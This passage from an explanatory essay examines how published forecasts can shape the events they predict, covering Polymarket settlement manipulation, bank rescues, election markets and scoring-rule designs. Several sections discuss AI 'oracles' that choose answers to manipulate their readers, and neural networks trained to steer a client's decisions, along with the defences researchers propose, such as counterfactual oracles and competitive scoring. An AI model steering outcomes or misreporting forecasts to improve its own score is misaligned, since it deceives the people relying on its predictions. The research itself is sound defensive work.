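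It is hard to learn much about track records from single incidents like those, but Bitcoin contracts provide thousands of cases. In February 2026 Polymarket launched one that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, found that after the launch, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the resulting price change reversed within ten seconds, whereas a change caused by real news should have lasted. The jump was nearly four times as large in windows where a rise and a fall were about equally likely, and the outcome was therefore easiest to change.

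Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of windows with the most unusual last-second trading as manipulated, without looking at who won the bets. The table shows how often the underdog won when the late trading went against the favourite. I assumed underdog prices of 41 cents and 5 cents to calculate what a trader responsible for that late trading would earn, before the cost of moving Bitcoin's price.

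| Situation just before the close | Underdog wins | Trader's expected profit per contract | Expected Brier score of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near even, normal window | 41% | 0 cents | 0.24 |
| Near even, late push | 65% | 24 cents | 0.29 |
| Nearly decided, normal window | 1% | −4 cents | 0.01 |
| Nearly decided, late push | 34% | 29 cents | 0.31 |

The trader in the last row buys contracts at 5 cents and wins a third of the time. This trader may know nothing about Bitcoin, but would seem to have extraordinary foresight to anyone who saw only the bets. The other traders would look badly overconfident, even though their 95% was reasonable given everything that had happened until then. A profit shows that the event was more likely than the price implied, and a trader can achieve that either by finding a mistaken price or by steering the outcome so that the price becomes mistaken.

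The researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 wallets as likely manipulators. These wallets made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even in the rest, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The contrast is only suggestive, because the researchers picked the wallets for their profits in those same windows, and some were probably lucky. Comparing versions of the contract gives more convincing evidence. In the fifteen-minute version, last-second trading rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling the five-minute contracts on an average price, soon taken over the final 60 seconds, so a ten-second push counts for only a sixth as much. The burst of trading then largely disappeared, and the remaining late pushes no longer decided who won.

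Elections offer fewer opportunities, but a candidate can lose on purpose or just campaign less. Kalshi forbids candidates to trade on their own races. The law professor Joshua Mitts told Levy that a candidate in a small local race could also encourage people to bet on them, which would give the bettors a reason to vote. This might be enough to change the result of a race decided by 100 votes, although the bets would have to be large to motivate anyone.

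### Officials who act on the price

Governments also want to change events, but for good reasons rather than for money like the traders above. In 2010, Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Simpson Prescott analysed a problem that arises when officials act on a price. The price then has to reflect the officials' expected response, so it may no longer reveal the information they need.

Suppose traders know a bank's chance of failing and officials don't. The officials want to rescue any bank with more than a 50% chance of failing, and a rescue cuts that chance to 10%. If a contract pays $1 when a bank fails, the contract on a sound bank with a 10% chance of failing should trade at 10 cents. The contract on a weak bank with an 80% chance should also trade at 10 cents if traders expect a rescue. Officials who see a price of 10 cents can't tell whether the bank is sound or weak. If they do nothing,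 the weak bank's contract should cost 80 cents, but at 80 cents they would rescue the bank, and the contract should cost 10. No price is accurate, for the same reason that no forecast was accurate in the epidemic example, where the policy response jumped at a threshold.

Bond and colleagues showed that officials can interpret the price correctly if they have good enough information of their own. A supervisor who has read the weak bank's accounts, and knows that its chance of failing without a rescue can't be below 30%, can infer from a price of 10 cents that traders expect a rescue. The price is therefore more useful as a supplement to officials' own work than as a replacement for it. The paper also suggests a second contract that pays out if officials step in. Its price would distinguish the weak bank from the sound one, though anyone holding that contract would gain from persuading officials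 that a rescue was necessary.

Accuracy scores don't show whether a market has influenced the event it prices. If officials rescue every weak bank, a price of 10 cents on failure is calibrated for weak and sound banks alike, and someone who looked only at the record might conclude that the market had never priced a bank in trouble.

Diercks and colleagues recommend Kalshi's prices to policymakers as a source of real-time expectations, partly to check how well people understand the Fed's messages. Using them this way is fairly safe, because the Fed wants to know what people expect it to do. But Kalshi also lists recession contracts. If the Fed cut interest rates whenever the price of those contracts rose, traders would expect the cuts and the price would rise less. A price that stayed low could then mean either that the economy was healthy or that traders trusted the Fed to respond.

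### Regulation and the midterms

American regulators mostly made it easier to open these markets in 2026. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees Kalshi, withdrew a 2024 proposal to ban contracts on elections. A CFTC staff advisory reaffirmed that event contracts must meet the federal requirement that listed contracts not be readily susceptible to manipulation. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved similar yes-or-no options on stock indexes, with horizons of a day or longer. These are harder to manipulate than a five-minute contract, although Dai and colleagues point out that the risk also depends on how each contract settles.

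Many states moved the other way. Half of them have laws against betting on elections, Levy reports, and several were in court over whether they can apply their gambling laws to the platforms, which the courts had not settled by election day. Some election officials acted on their own. Election workers in Delaware County, Pennsylvania, already have to swear not to bet on the election, and the county's elections director asked for the oath to cover prediction market trading too.

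The platforms themselves took action in the two cases with the clearest results. On 31 August Kalshi announced a fine and a three-year suspension for Laurie Buckhout, a Republican candidate for Congress in North Carolina who had traded on her own race. Polymarket announced its change to the Bitcoin contracts two weeks after Bloomberg reported on the research. Neither measure addresses people who simply react to a price.

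Traders bet more than $1.48 billion on the November elections, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Post-election assessments mostly measured the markets' accuracy, and by early December no published study had shown that the odds changed any result. An effect would be hard to detect because Polymarket's final odds on the House were within the range of the poll-based forecasts that Morris lists, so a Republican who gave up and stayed home might have been reacting to any of them. It would be easier to look for an effect in the thinly traded House markets, where a researcher could check whether donations followed sudden price jumps that no news explained.

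The odds did affect what some people believed about the count. During the Los Angeles mayoral primary, traders had favoured the Republican Spencer Pratt to finish second and reach the runoff. When the count went against him, Levy reports, online influencers accused officials of cheating and cited the odds as evidence. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) reported fears of the same thing before the midterms. In such cases a wrong forecast does harm because people trust the market's record more than the vote.

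## How can foresight be separated from influence?

Forecasters can learn more about what would have happened if nobody had acted on their forecasts by changing the question, or by changing who sees the answer and when. A longer record can't show this. Each method has a drawback, usually a less useful forecast or the loss of most of the data, and no field can use them all.

### Saying what the forecast assumes

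A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each way people might respond. In the epidemic example from Boeken and colleagues, no single probability is correct, but a forecaster can say that a surge is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The government then orders distancing, no surge follows, and the forecast for distancing gets a perfect score of 0.

Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast exists if the forecast can affect the event only by changing which action people take, and no hidden factor influences both the action and the event. Let fₐ(p) be the event's chance if people take action a after the forecaster has published p for that action. Under these conditions, fₐ(p) has the same value, qₐ, whatever p is. Its graph is a flat line that crosses the diagonal f(p) = p exactly once, so qₐ is the only correct forecast for that action.

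They also prove the converse. If the forecast can affect the event by any route that bypasses the stated action, a correct forecast may exist by luck but isn't guaranteed, because the event might respond along that route as the epidemic did, leaving no forecast correct.

A forecast can easily change the outcome even when its stated condition holds. Suppose a forecaster gives a surge a 90% chance if the government issues no distancing order. Frightened readers stay at home anyway, and the chance falls to 60%. The forecast is wrong even though the government issued no order. The forecaster could instead condition on how many people the average person meets each day, which covers voluntary distancing too. But no official can set that number, so the forecast becomes harder to act on. Boeken and colleagues concede that their assumption may be hard to justify in practice.

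Their other example, the temperature projections of the IPCC (the UN's climate science panel), fits the theorem better. The IPCC projects warming for several possible paths of emissions. Leaving aside schemes to reflect sunlight, a projection can reduce warming only by changing what people emit. Real emissions never follow a scenario exactly, so anyone scoring an old projection has to correct for the difference. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues did this for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed warming without the correction, and 14 matched with it. This kind of correction is more trustworthy for climate projections than for forecasts based on a central bank's assumed rate path, because scientists agree much more closely about how greenhouse gases trap heat than economists do about how interest rates affect the economy.

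A conditional forecast can be scored only for the condition that occurs. If the government orders distancing in every wave, a forecaster who says a surge was certain without it scores the same as one who says the chance was 5%. The unscored claim may even have persuaded the government to order distancing. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't in general stop forecasters from exploiting this.

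Observers could compare waves in which officials chose differently, but officials may have chosen for reasons the forecaster can't see. Suppose half of all waves are severe, and the chance of a surge is as follows.

| | Severe wave | Mild wave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No distancing | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Distancing | 45% | 15% | 30% |

Suppose officials use private hospital data to identify severe waves and order distancing only in those. Surges follow 45% of the waves with distancing and 30% of those without. A forecaster who correctly said that distancing cuts the average chance of a surge from 60% to 30% would look wrong in both cases. One who said 45% with distancing and 30% without would look perfectly calibrated, but anyone who took those numbers as advice would conclude that distancing causes surges. If officials believed that and stopped ordering distancing, surges would follow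 60% of waves.

Publishing all four numbers solves the problem if the forecaster knows which waves are severe, but it leaves fewer cases to score in each branch. Prediction markets have the same problem. An exchange can list a contract on whether a party will win if it nominates a certain candidate, and refund traders if it nominates someone else. A high price may mean that she is a strong candidate, or that the party would nominate her only in a year when it was going to win anyway.

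### Hiding the forecast until the outcome is known

A sealed forecast is recorded in advance but kept from anyone who could act on it. The event's chance then can't depend on the forecast, so McCarthy's assumption holds and the Brier score rewards honesty again. To prove the date, the forecaster can deposit the text with a notary or publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the text, but a different text would not match it. The forecaster also has to promise to open every forecast, because otherwise they could seal a thousand contradictory predictions and open only those that came true.

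Federal Reserve staff have produced nearly sealed forecasts for decades. Before each rate-setting meeting, they forecast the economy in the Tealbook, formerly the Greenbook, which the public sees five years later, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Tealbook (formerly Greenbook) Data Sets*. *Fed’s forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises* compares 318 of these documents, from July 1980 to December 2019, with the consensus of private forecasters published in the same month. For consumer price inflation over the next four quarters, the average squared error was 1.63 for the staff and 1.58 for the private forecasters, a typical miss of about 1.3 percentage points for each.

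The staff did better in the earlier years, in line with Romer and Romer's result, and generally worse from the early 2000s onwards.

The public couldn't react to these forecasts, but the Fed's rate-setting committee could. The Federal Reserve's *Transcripts and other historical materials* confirms that the committee, whose decisions can change the outcome, receives the Tealbook before each meeting. During the deflation scare of the early 2000s, the staff's forecasts differed noticeably from private ones and turned out to be wrong. But the committee had cut its rate to 1% by June 2003, partly to prevent deflation. The staff's warning may therefore have helped prevent what it warned of, which would explain some of the error, although rate cuts act too slowly to explain all of it.

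Officials' own forecasts are harder still to interpret. In 2008 Romer and Romer found that policymakers only did worse when they tried to improve on the staff's forecasts. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, found that policymakers had done better than the staff in more recent years, especially when the economy was weak or uncertain. Central Banking's *FOMC members’ narratives add value to projections, finds paper* describes Cleveland Fed research that also found value in the officials' contributions. These officials may know more about the economy, but they also know more about what they intend to do, whereas the staff have to assume a policy. An official who beats the staff by knowing their own plans has shown control over the outcome rather than foresight.

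The long delay is also a drawback. The public Tealbooks run to December 2020, so outsiders can't yet check whether the staff foresaw the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Sealing does the least harm in elections, where a forecaster could wait until the polls close to publish. It does more harm when a critic seals a warning about a bank, because the warning can't protect depositors while it is secret.

### Withholding a few answers at random

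A forecaster can publish some forecasts and be scored only on those that stay hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, worried that an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions, could choose answers that manipulate its readers. In their design, called a counterfactual oracle, chance decides whether anyone will read a given answer. If the answer stays hidden, an automated system scores it once the outcome is known. If people read it, the oracle receives no reward, whatever the outcome.

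Suppose the oracle's answer stays hidden with probability ε, and the event has a chance of q₀ when nobody reads the forecast. The expected Brier penalty for a forecast of p is

ε[(p − q₀)² + q₀(1 − q₀)].

The response function f(p) drops out because it matters only when people read the answer, so the best forecast is q₀ however small ε is. The oracle also has no reason to soften a warning that might prevent the outcome it predicts. In Nineveh, it would have forecast the city's destruction, as Jonah did.

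Armstrong and O'Rourke tested a way to separate foresight from influence by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the prediction, each company makes a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from unread predictions, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For a company that would make 6 if the prediction went unread, it predicted 6, and publication raised the profit to 7.8. A published prediction would have to be 10.5 to come true. Scoring the published predictions would therefore penalize the network, even though it had learned to predict unread profits perfectly.

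The main drawback is having fewer forecasts to score. If a forecaster makes 500 forecasts and withholds 10% of them, only 50 are left to score. Suppose every event really has a 70% chance and the forecaster says so, for an expected score of 0.21. The average of 50 scores is typically off by about 0.026, compared with 0.008 for all 500. That is too imprecise to tell this forecaster from one whose expected score is 0.19. Withholding half would leave 250 to score, but users would go without 250 forecasts instead of 50.

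The cases where the answer is hidden must also test the forecast. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an oracle is asked whether a medical treatment will work, and its answer is useful only if somebody tries the treatment even when the answer stays hidden. Users also cannot put the same question to a second oracle when the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. Two oracles would have to hide their answers on the same occasions.

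That condition is hard to meet outside a laboratory. If a pollster hides one forecast, voters still see dozens of others, so the hidden cases don't show what happens without polls.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the system uses to choose them. The system works out what would happen if nobody read its answer, and then users read it. Users get every forecast, but nobody ever observes the unread case, so the system's accuracy can't be scored and depends on whether its model is right.

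### Measuring the influence itself

Hidden forecasts measure foresight. Comparing them with published forecasts measures influence, provided that chance decides which ones the forecaster publishes. The critic who warned about 20 banks and saw eight runs could have published ten of the warnings at random and sealed the rest. We would then expect runs at four of the ten banks in the published warnings, whether the critic was skilled or ignorant. Among the ten banks in the sealed warnings, we would expect eight runs if the critic was skilled and none if the critic was ignorant. When all 20 warnings were public, the skilled and ignorant critics had identical records.

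The method needs many forecasts to detect small effects. With 50 events in each group and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10,

or 10 percentage points. A difference has to be about 20 points to stand out from chance, and the true effect has to be about 28 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That would catch a critic who starts bank runs, but not a forecaster who shifts an election by half a point. Withholding 10% of 500 forecasts gives groups of 50 and 450, and a standard error of about 7.5 points.

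Forecasts may have influenced outcomes even if bank runs were equally common in the two groups. If published warnings raised the chance of a run by 20 points at half the banks that received them and lowered it by 20 at the other half, the average would not change. A published warning can also frighten customers of a bank whose own warning stayed sealed, which makes the comparison understate the warnings' influence.

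Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, go a step further and randomise what the forecast says. Their test gives each case a prediction of "yes" or "no" by coin toss, before anyone trains or uses a model, and then checks whether the two groups turn out differently. If the event happens to a share α₀ of the cases marked "no" and α₁ of those marked "yes", they estimate that each group needs

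N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

cases to detect the effect at the 5% significance level. For rates of 50% and 60%, this is about 190 per group. For 50% and 51%, it is about 19,000. These figures are optimistic, because at that size the average result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of finding it takes roughly twice as many cases.

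They knew of no data collected to study this kind of influence, so they used data from a Japanese fashion website that had randomly placed recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position affected clicks in the men's section but not detectably in the women's. The men's effect was so small that tests on samples of 100,000 detected it only about half the time. Because a position on a web page isn't a forecast, the result mostly shows how hard small effects are to find. The test is also harder to justify than withholding predictions, since half the people involved receive a prediction that nobody believes. That may be acceptable for clothing recommendations, but a hospital can't tell randomly chosen patients that they are going to die.

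A related approach is to measure how much influence a forecaster could have, whether or not it uses that influence. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) define this in *Performative Power* as the largest average change in people's behaviour or circumstances that a firm could cause by choosing a different action, such as deploying a different predictive model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner apply the idea to published traffic predictions, where it measures how much a platform could shift traffic by changing its predictions. Investigators can use the measure in advance to see what a firm could do, or afterwards to see what it did.

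Hardt and colleagues prove that a firm with little performative power can gain little by steering outcomes. If an honest forecast is a fixed point, and no other forecast would move the event's chance by more than P, then steering can improve the expected Brier score by at most P. For example, if a forecaster can change a candidate's chance of winning by at most one percentage point, steering accounts for at most 0.01 of the score, and observers can read the rest of the record as if the forecasts had no influence. High performative power shows only that steering was possible.

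In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured the power of search engines, which rank results partly by predicting what people will click, to influence those clicks. More than 80 volunteers installed a browser extension that rearranged their search results at random. Over five months and about 57,000 searches, moving Google's top result down one place cut its clicks by 42%. This suggests that a search engine partly predicts and partly causes clicks on its top result. The experiment didn't need Google's cooperation, which makes it a useful model for auditing other forecasters, although the volunteers may not be typical users.

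Experiments like this work because thousands of people search separately. A central bank publishes one projection for one economy, so researchers have to rely on accidents, such as the 1932 list of borrowing banks, whose contents depended on the date of a loan. Hardt and colleagues suggest looking for accidents in how platforms display content. If two videos have almost the same predicted value but one gets a better slot, most of the difference in views comes from the slot. This gives a minimum for performative power, because some other action by the platform might have had a larger effect. Natural experiments place no burden on users, but researchers can't choose when they happen or which forecasts they affect.

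### Forecasting too close to the event for anyone to respond

Epidemic forecasters often avoid influence by scoring only short-term forecasts. During the Covid-19 pandemic, research groups pooled their forecasts in public "hubs". According to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, the American hub collected forecasts from more than 90 teams, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published them every week. *The influence of ensemble size and composition* reports that the European hub collected forecasts one to four weeks ahead for 32 countries, and that the EU's disease agency used the hub's combined forecast in public statements. Officials and the public could react to these forecasts, but a new policy takes time to affect the number of reported cases.

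*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram et al., 2021) used this delay. Thirteen teams forecast cases and deaths up to four weeks ahead in late 2020, and the researchers announced beforehand that they would concentrate on the first two weeks. They explain that longer scenarios can't be scored directly because they usually describe something that never happens. In October, several models correctly detected that German cases were rising. The curve then flattened, probably because of a partial lockdown and new testing rules, and this made forecasts for more than two weeks ahead inaccurate.

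The right horizon depends on the outcome. The table shows the average error for Germany of the hub's median forecast and of a simple baseline.

| | Hub forecast | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, one week ahead | 11,534 | 18,475 |
| Cases, two weeks ahead | 37,620 | 32,690 |
| Deaths, one week ahead | 200 | 479 |
| Deaths, two weeks ahead | 334 | 835 |

Forecasts of cases stopped beating the baseline after a week, while forecasts of deaths were still far better than it after two. This makes sense because most people who will die in the next two weeks are already infected, so neither a forecast nor a lockdown can prevent their infections.

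Austrian data suggest a similar limit. *Estimation of exogenous drivers to predict COVID-19 pandemic* made three four-week forecasts for 2020 by extending the current trend. One stayed accurate for all four weeks. Another stayed accurate for two weeks, until a light lockdown began, and the third for two and a half weeks, until the government lifted a strict lockdown. These forecasts were made in hindsight, and Bracher and colleagues warn that such forecasts tend to look too good.

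Using short horizons sacrifices little data but makes forecasts much less useful. A forecast that comes too late for policy to change the outcome can't help anyone prevent it, though it can help hospitals prepare beds and staff. The method also fails when people can react before the forecast comes due. Depositors can empty a bank in a day, and on Polymarket the five-minute Bitcoin contracts were easier to manipulate than the fifteen-minute ones.

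### What each field allows

Warnings about banks offer the fewest ways to separate foresight from influence, because runs are rare and fast and a hidden warning protects nobody. Election forecasts are the easiest to seal or to show to only some people, but their effects are small, so measuring them requires very large samples.

| Method | Central banks | Bank warnings | Credit ratings | Election forecasts | Prediction markets |
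|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional forecast | Works for a few interest rate paths, but only one happens | Can assume no rescue, but depositors still react directly | Can assume that rating triggers stay unused | Little use, because voters react in too many ways | Works with contracts that refund traders if the condition fails |
| Sealed forecast | Staff forecasts, hidden from the public but not from rate-setters | Possible, but protects no depositors | Possible for a second, private grade | Easy until the polls close | Impossible for the price, which traders have to see |
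| Random publication | Impractical with one economy and one audience | Too few runs, and warnings spread between banks | Impractical, because investors and contracts need the grade | Works by household, but needs huge samples | Can hide prices from some visitors, but not from traders |
| Natural experiment | Market moves in the half hour around an announcement | The 1932 list of borrowers | Changes in labels or rules that leave borrowers unchanged | Results published before some regions had voted | Price jumps that no news explains |
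| Short horizon | Works for inflation over the next few months | Fails, because a run can take a day | Weak, because triggers act at once and few firms default within weeks | Final forecasts leave voters little time, but earlier ones may already have had an effect | Fails if traders can change the outcome in seconds |

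## Can a scoring rule remove the incentive to influence?

Sealing forecasts, withholding some, or making them at the last minute deprives people of information they could have used. A scoring rule that gives forecasters nothing to gain by influencing the outcome would avoid this loss, because every forecast could stay public. Several such rules exist, but each needs assumptions that many public forecasts don't meet.

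### Why ordinary scores fail on conditional forecasts

Suppose a hospital reserves a scarce treatment for patients whose forecast risk of death is above 15% even with the treatment. One patient's risk is 10% with it and 50% without it. If the forecaster reports these risks honestly, the hospital withholds the treatment and the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely reports a 16% risk with treatment, the patient gets the treatment, which in this case helps the patient and improves the expected score to about 0.09.

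Boeken and colleagues prove that a case like this exists for any ordinary score under which a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event can beat a correct forecast of a hard one, as it can under the Brier and logarithmic scores. The theorem holds even if the forecast affects the event only by changing which action people take, a condition that guarantees that a correct conditional forecast exists. It also holds if people choose partly at random, so that every action has some chance of being taken.

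### Scoring only the error

The forecaster in that example gained by swapping an uncertain event for a more predictable one. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose leaving the event's uncertainty out of the score and keeping only the error, (p − f(p))². Nobody observes f(p), but an observer can estimate the error from several similar events that received the same forecast. If the forecaster said p for n events and a share s of them happened, the score is

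(p − s)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck, since even a correct forecast rarely matches the share exactly. For two events, the formula simplifies to (p − y₁)(p − y₂), where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Each factor averages p − f(p), so if the events are independent, the product averages (p − f(p))².

A single outcome is not enough to construct a score whose expected value equals the squared error between the forecast and the event's chance. For a given forecast, the expected value of any score based on one outcome is linear in that chance, while the squared error is quadratic.

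Under this score, the newspaper that could honestly put the chance of a bank run at 10%, 60% or 90% expects 0 for each of those forecasts. Announcing that a run is certain, which gave it the best Brier score, now makes its expected score 0.003 worse. The method works even if forecasts affect outcomes in ways other than through people's actions, but it does require that a correct forecast exist. If the forecasts are conditional, the score still doesn't penalize a lie about an action nobody takes.

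The score is noisy. A forecaster who correctly says 50% for each of two events scores 0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability. With ten such events, the score typically differs from its average by about 0.04, four times the 0.01 lost to a 10-point error. The noise doesn't change which forecasts get the best average score, but it makes short records nearly useless.

The events also have to be independent. If a run on one bank always sets off a run on the other, y₁ and y₂ are equal and the product is just the Brier score. Presidential election results in different states are correlated too, though less strongly, and a central bank's interest rate path has no comparable event to pair it with.

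A forecaster's own uncertainty can bring back the incentive to steer. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event's chance is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. Its best forecast is 50%, which has a squared error of 0.04 from the true chance. For a coin toss, the error is zero because the forecaster knows the chance is 50%. So the forecaster gains by steering people towards events whose chances it knows well, even if the outcomes are completely uncertain.

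### A salary and an audit

Chan suggests paying the forecaster a fixed salary and imposing a penalty if an audit finds a misstatement. Expected pay is K − c·D(p, q), where K is the salary, c the penalty, p the forecast, q the event's underlying chance, and D the probability that the audit finds a misstatement. D is zero only for an honest forecast. The forecaster can't gain by moving the event, because the salary doesn't depend on what happens.

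Adding audits to a proper score works less well. Suppose publication moves the chance a fraction w of the way towards the forecast, and the audit adds an expected penalty of A(p − q)² to the Brier score. If the audit is strong enough, the best-scoring forecast is off by

w(q − ½)/(1 + A − 2w).

With w = 0.2 and an underlying chance of 70%, an audit with A = 1 lowers the best-scoring forecast from about 77% to 72.5%. No finite penalty lowers it to 70%, because the expected penalty depends on the square of the gap between the forecast and the underlying chance, much as the Brier score squares the forecast's error, so it is very small when the gap is small.

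The salary scheme is weak because its auditor has to know the real chance, or at least recognise a forecast far from it. An auditor who knew the real chance wouldn't need a forecaster. An investigator could instead compare the published forecast with the firm's internal estimates, and Chan mentions subpoenaing documents. That would catch a dishonest forecaster but not an incompetent one, and a fixed salary gives forecasters no reason to become more competent.

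An audited forecaster may also have a bad public record. In Chan's election model, a confident forecast keeps the favourite's supporters at home. If an honest forecaster sees that the favourite has an underlying 80% chance of winning and publishes that figure, the real chance falls to 69%.

### Raising the stakes

With the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast misstates the chance by f′(p)(p − ½), where f′(p) measures the forecaster's influence. Oesterheld and colleagues found that other proper scores can make this error as small as anyone likes, provided the event has only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. They use exponential scores. In one version, the penalty is e^(kp)(kp − 1) if the event doesn't happen and k·e^(kp) less if it does. The misstatement becomes

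p − f(p) = f′(p)/k,

so a large k makes it small. If f′(p) is never more than L in either direction, the error is at most L/k.

For the newspaper, L is about 1.25, so k = 25 limits the error to 5 points. Its best forecast is then about 94.5%, after which the chance of a run is 92.5%. This forecast is more honest than announcing that a run is certain.

However, the stakes are very uneven. With k = 25, the same misstatement lowers the expected score about 485 million times as much for an event with a 90% chance as for one with a 10% chance. A client who paid a forecaster this way would offer a huge reward for care on very likely events and a negligible one on very unlikely events. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper score with such a guarantee has this defect, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

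No proper score gives the same guarantee for three or more outcomes, as when the newspaper has to divide 100% between a full run, a slow loss of deposits and calm. For small amounts of influence, the smallest error any score can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the influence. This is roughly because a forecast with two outcomes can only move up or down a line, so the stakes can climb steeply all along it. Forecasts with three outcomes fill a triangle, so a forecaster can also shift them sideways, where the stakes barely change.

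### Forecasts that choose an action

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) discusses an intensive care unit that uses forecasts to decide who gets extra care. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. If the forecaster reports these probabilities, the hospital gives them the care and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16. If the forecaster instead reports 95% with care and 90% without, the hospital withholds it. Only the forecast without care is then scored, and it is correct, so the forecaster expects a better score of 0.09 and the track record doesn't reveal the lie. Most of these patients die because of it.

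Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. Suppose a client always takes the action that looks best according to a single forecaster. A score that treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the client prefers, cannot give the forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about the action taken without sometimes giving it an incentive to lie about the others.

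One way out is for the client not to follow the forecast every time. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, showed that to get honest forecasts for every action, the client must give each one some chance of happening. The client also divides the score by the probability with which it chose the action:

score = Brier score of the forecast for the action taken ÷ probability of taking that action.

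Suppose the hospital follows the forecast for 90% of these patients, chosen at random, and does the opposite for the rest. When the rarer choice comes up, its score counts ten times. This weighting offsets the choice's rarity on average, so the expected total for honest forecasts is the sum of the two Brier scores, 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives a 95% risk of death with care, the expected total is 0.81. But the hospital would deny care to one patient in ten, causing about seven extra deaths per hundred patients. It could do the opposite for only one patient in a hundred, but then each of those patients' scores would count a hundred times, and the record would be mostly noise.

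Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the client give the forecaster a share of the benefit instead. A hospital could pay the forecaster for each patient who survives, so the forecaster would want the hospital to give the care. This resembles McCarthy's idea of selling the business to the contractor whose actions decide its success. Sharing the benefit leads a single forecaster to recommend the best action, with no need to randomise.

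It does not get accurate probabilities, however. The forecaster earns the same by saying that 5% or 60% of patients die with care, because the hospital gives the care in both cases. Boeken and colleagues solve this by adding a bonus for accuracy that is too small to change which action the forecaster wants. If the hospital knows that the survival rates of its options differ by more than Δ, it can pay

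1 if the patient survives + Δ(1 − Brier score).

With Δ = 0.5, an honest forecaster expects a payment of 1.22, while one who persuades the hospital not to provide the care expects about 0.56. If two treatments differed by only one percentage point, the bonus could be at most 0.01, so accuracy would hardly affect the forecaster's pay.

The client also has to put a value on every outcome. Hudson objects that this is often difficult, and that some outcomes may change what clients want or their ability to report it. A public forecast also has no single client. Depositors, shareholders and taxpayers would each put a different value on a bank's survival. Manso's suggested fee for rating agencies, which borrowers pay only while they survive, is a payment of this kind, and it reflects the borrower's interest.

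### Scoring against a rival

Hudson's own method needs at least two forecasters and no values for outcomes. Each forecaster's score is

own Brier score − average Brier score of the others.

The forecasters submit their conditional forecasts, and the client judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gave for it. A more predictable event improves both scores equally, so the difference between them doesn't change. The table applies this to the intensive care unit, and values below zero are good.

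| A's forecast of deaths (with care, without) | B's forecast (with care, without) | Hospital's choice | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 90% | 20%, 90% | Care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95%, 90% | 20%, 90% | Care | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| 20%, 10% | 20%, 90% | No care | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 95%, 90% | 95%, 90% | No care | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |

In the second row, A understates the patients' chances with care, but the hospital follows B's better forecast and A loses. In the third, A exaggerates their chances without care, the hospital believes it, and A loses again. In the last row both lie and tie, but either could win by 0.56 by switching to the truth, which would lead the hospital to choose the care. Hudson proves that if the forecasters know the real chances, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their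 own forecast, and that the client takes the action it prefers in every equilibrium. Among scores that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of competition achieves this, so a client is unlikely to get it by accident.

A client such as a hospital can do better still by choosing at random among the options it would accept. The forecasters then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those options, and the hospital never has to try one it considers dangerous.

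The subtraction also helps with a single public forecast, such as the newspaper's. A second forecaster reads the newspaper's forecast, p, and submits a sealed one. If it knows how readers will react, it submits f(p), and the newspaper's expected score minus the second forecaster's is (p − f(p))². Boeken and colleagues estimate the same error from several events, but this method needs only one bank.

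Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated client usually took the action that looked best according to the forecasts, and training let the networks benefit from changing the client's choice. Networks trained on an ordinary score became the most accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions, and the client's benefit leveled off earlier and at a lower level. Networks trained against a copy of themselves became more accurate on both measures, and the client did better.

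In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer. Making two slightly different versions of the same network compete reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. The results also held when the client averaged the forecasts and when the Brier score replaced the logarithmic one.

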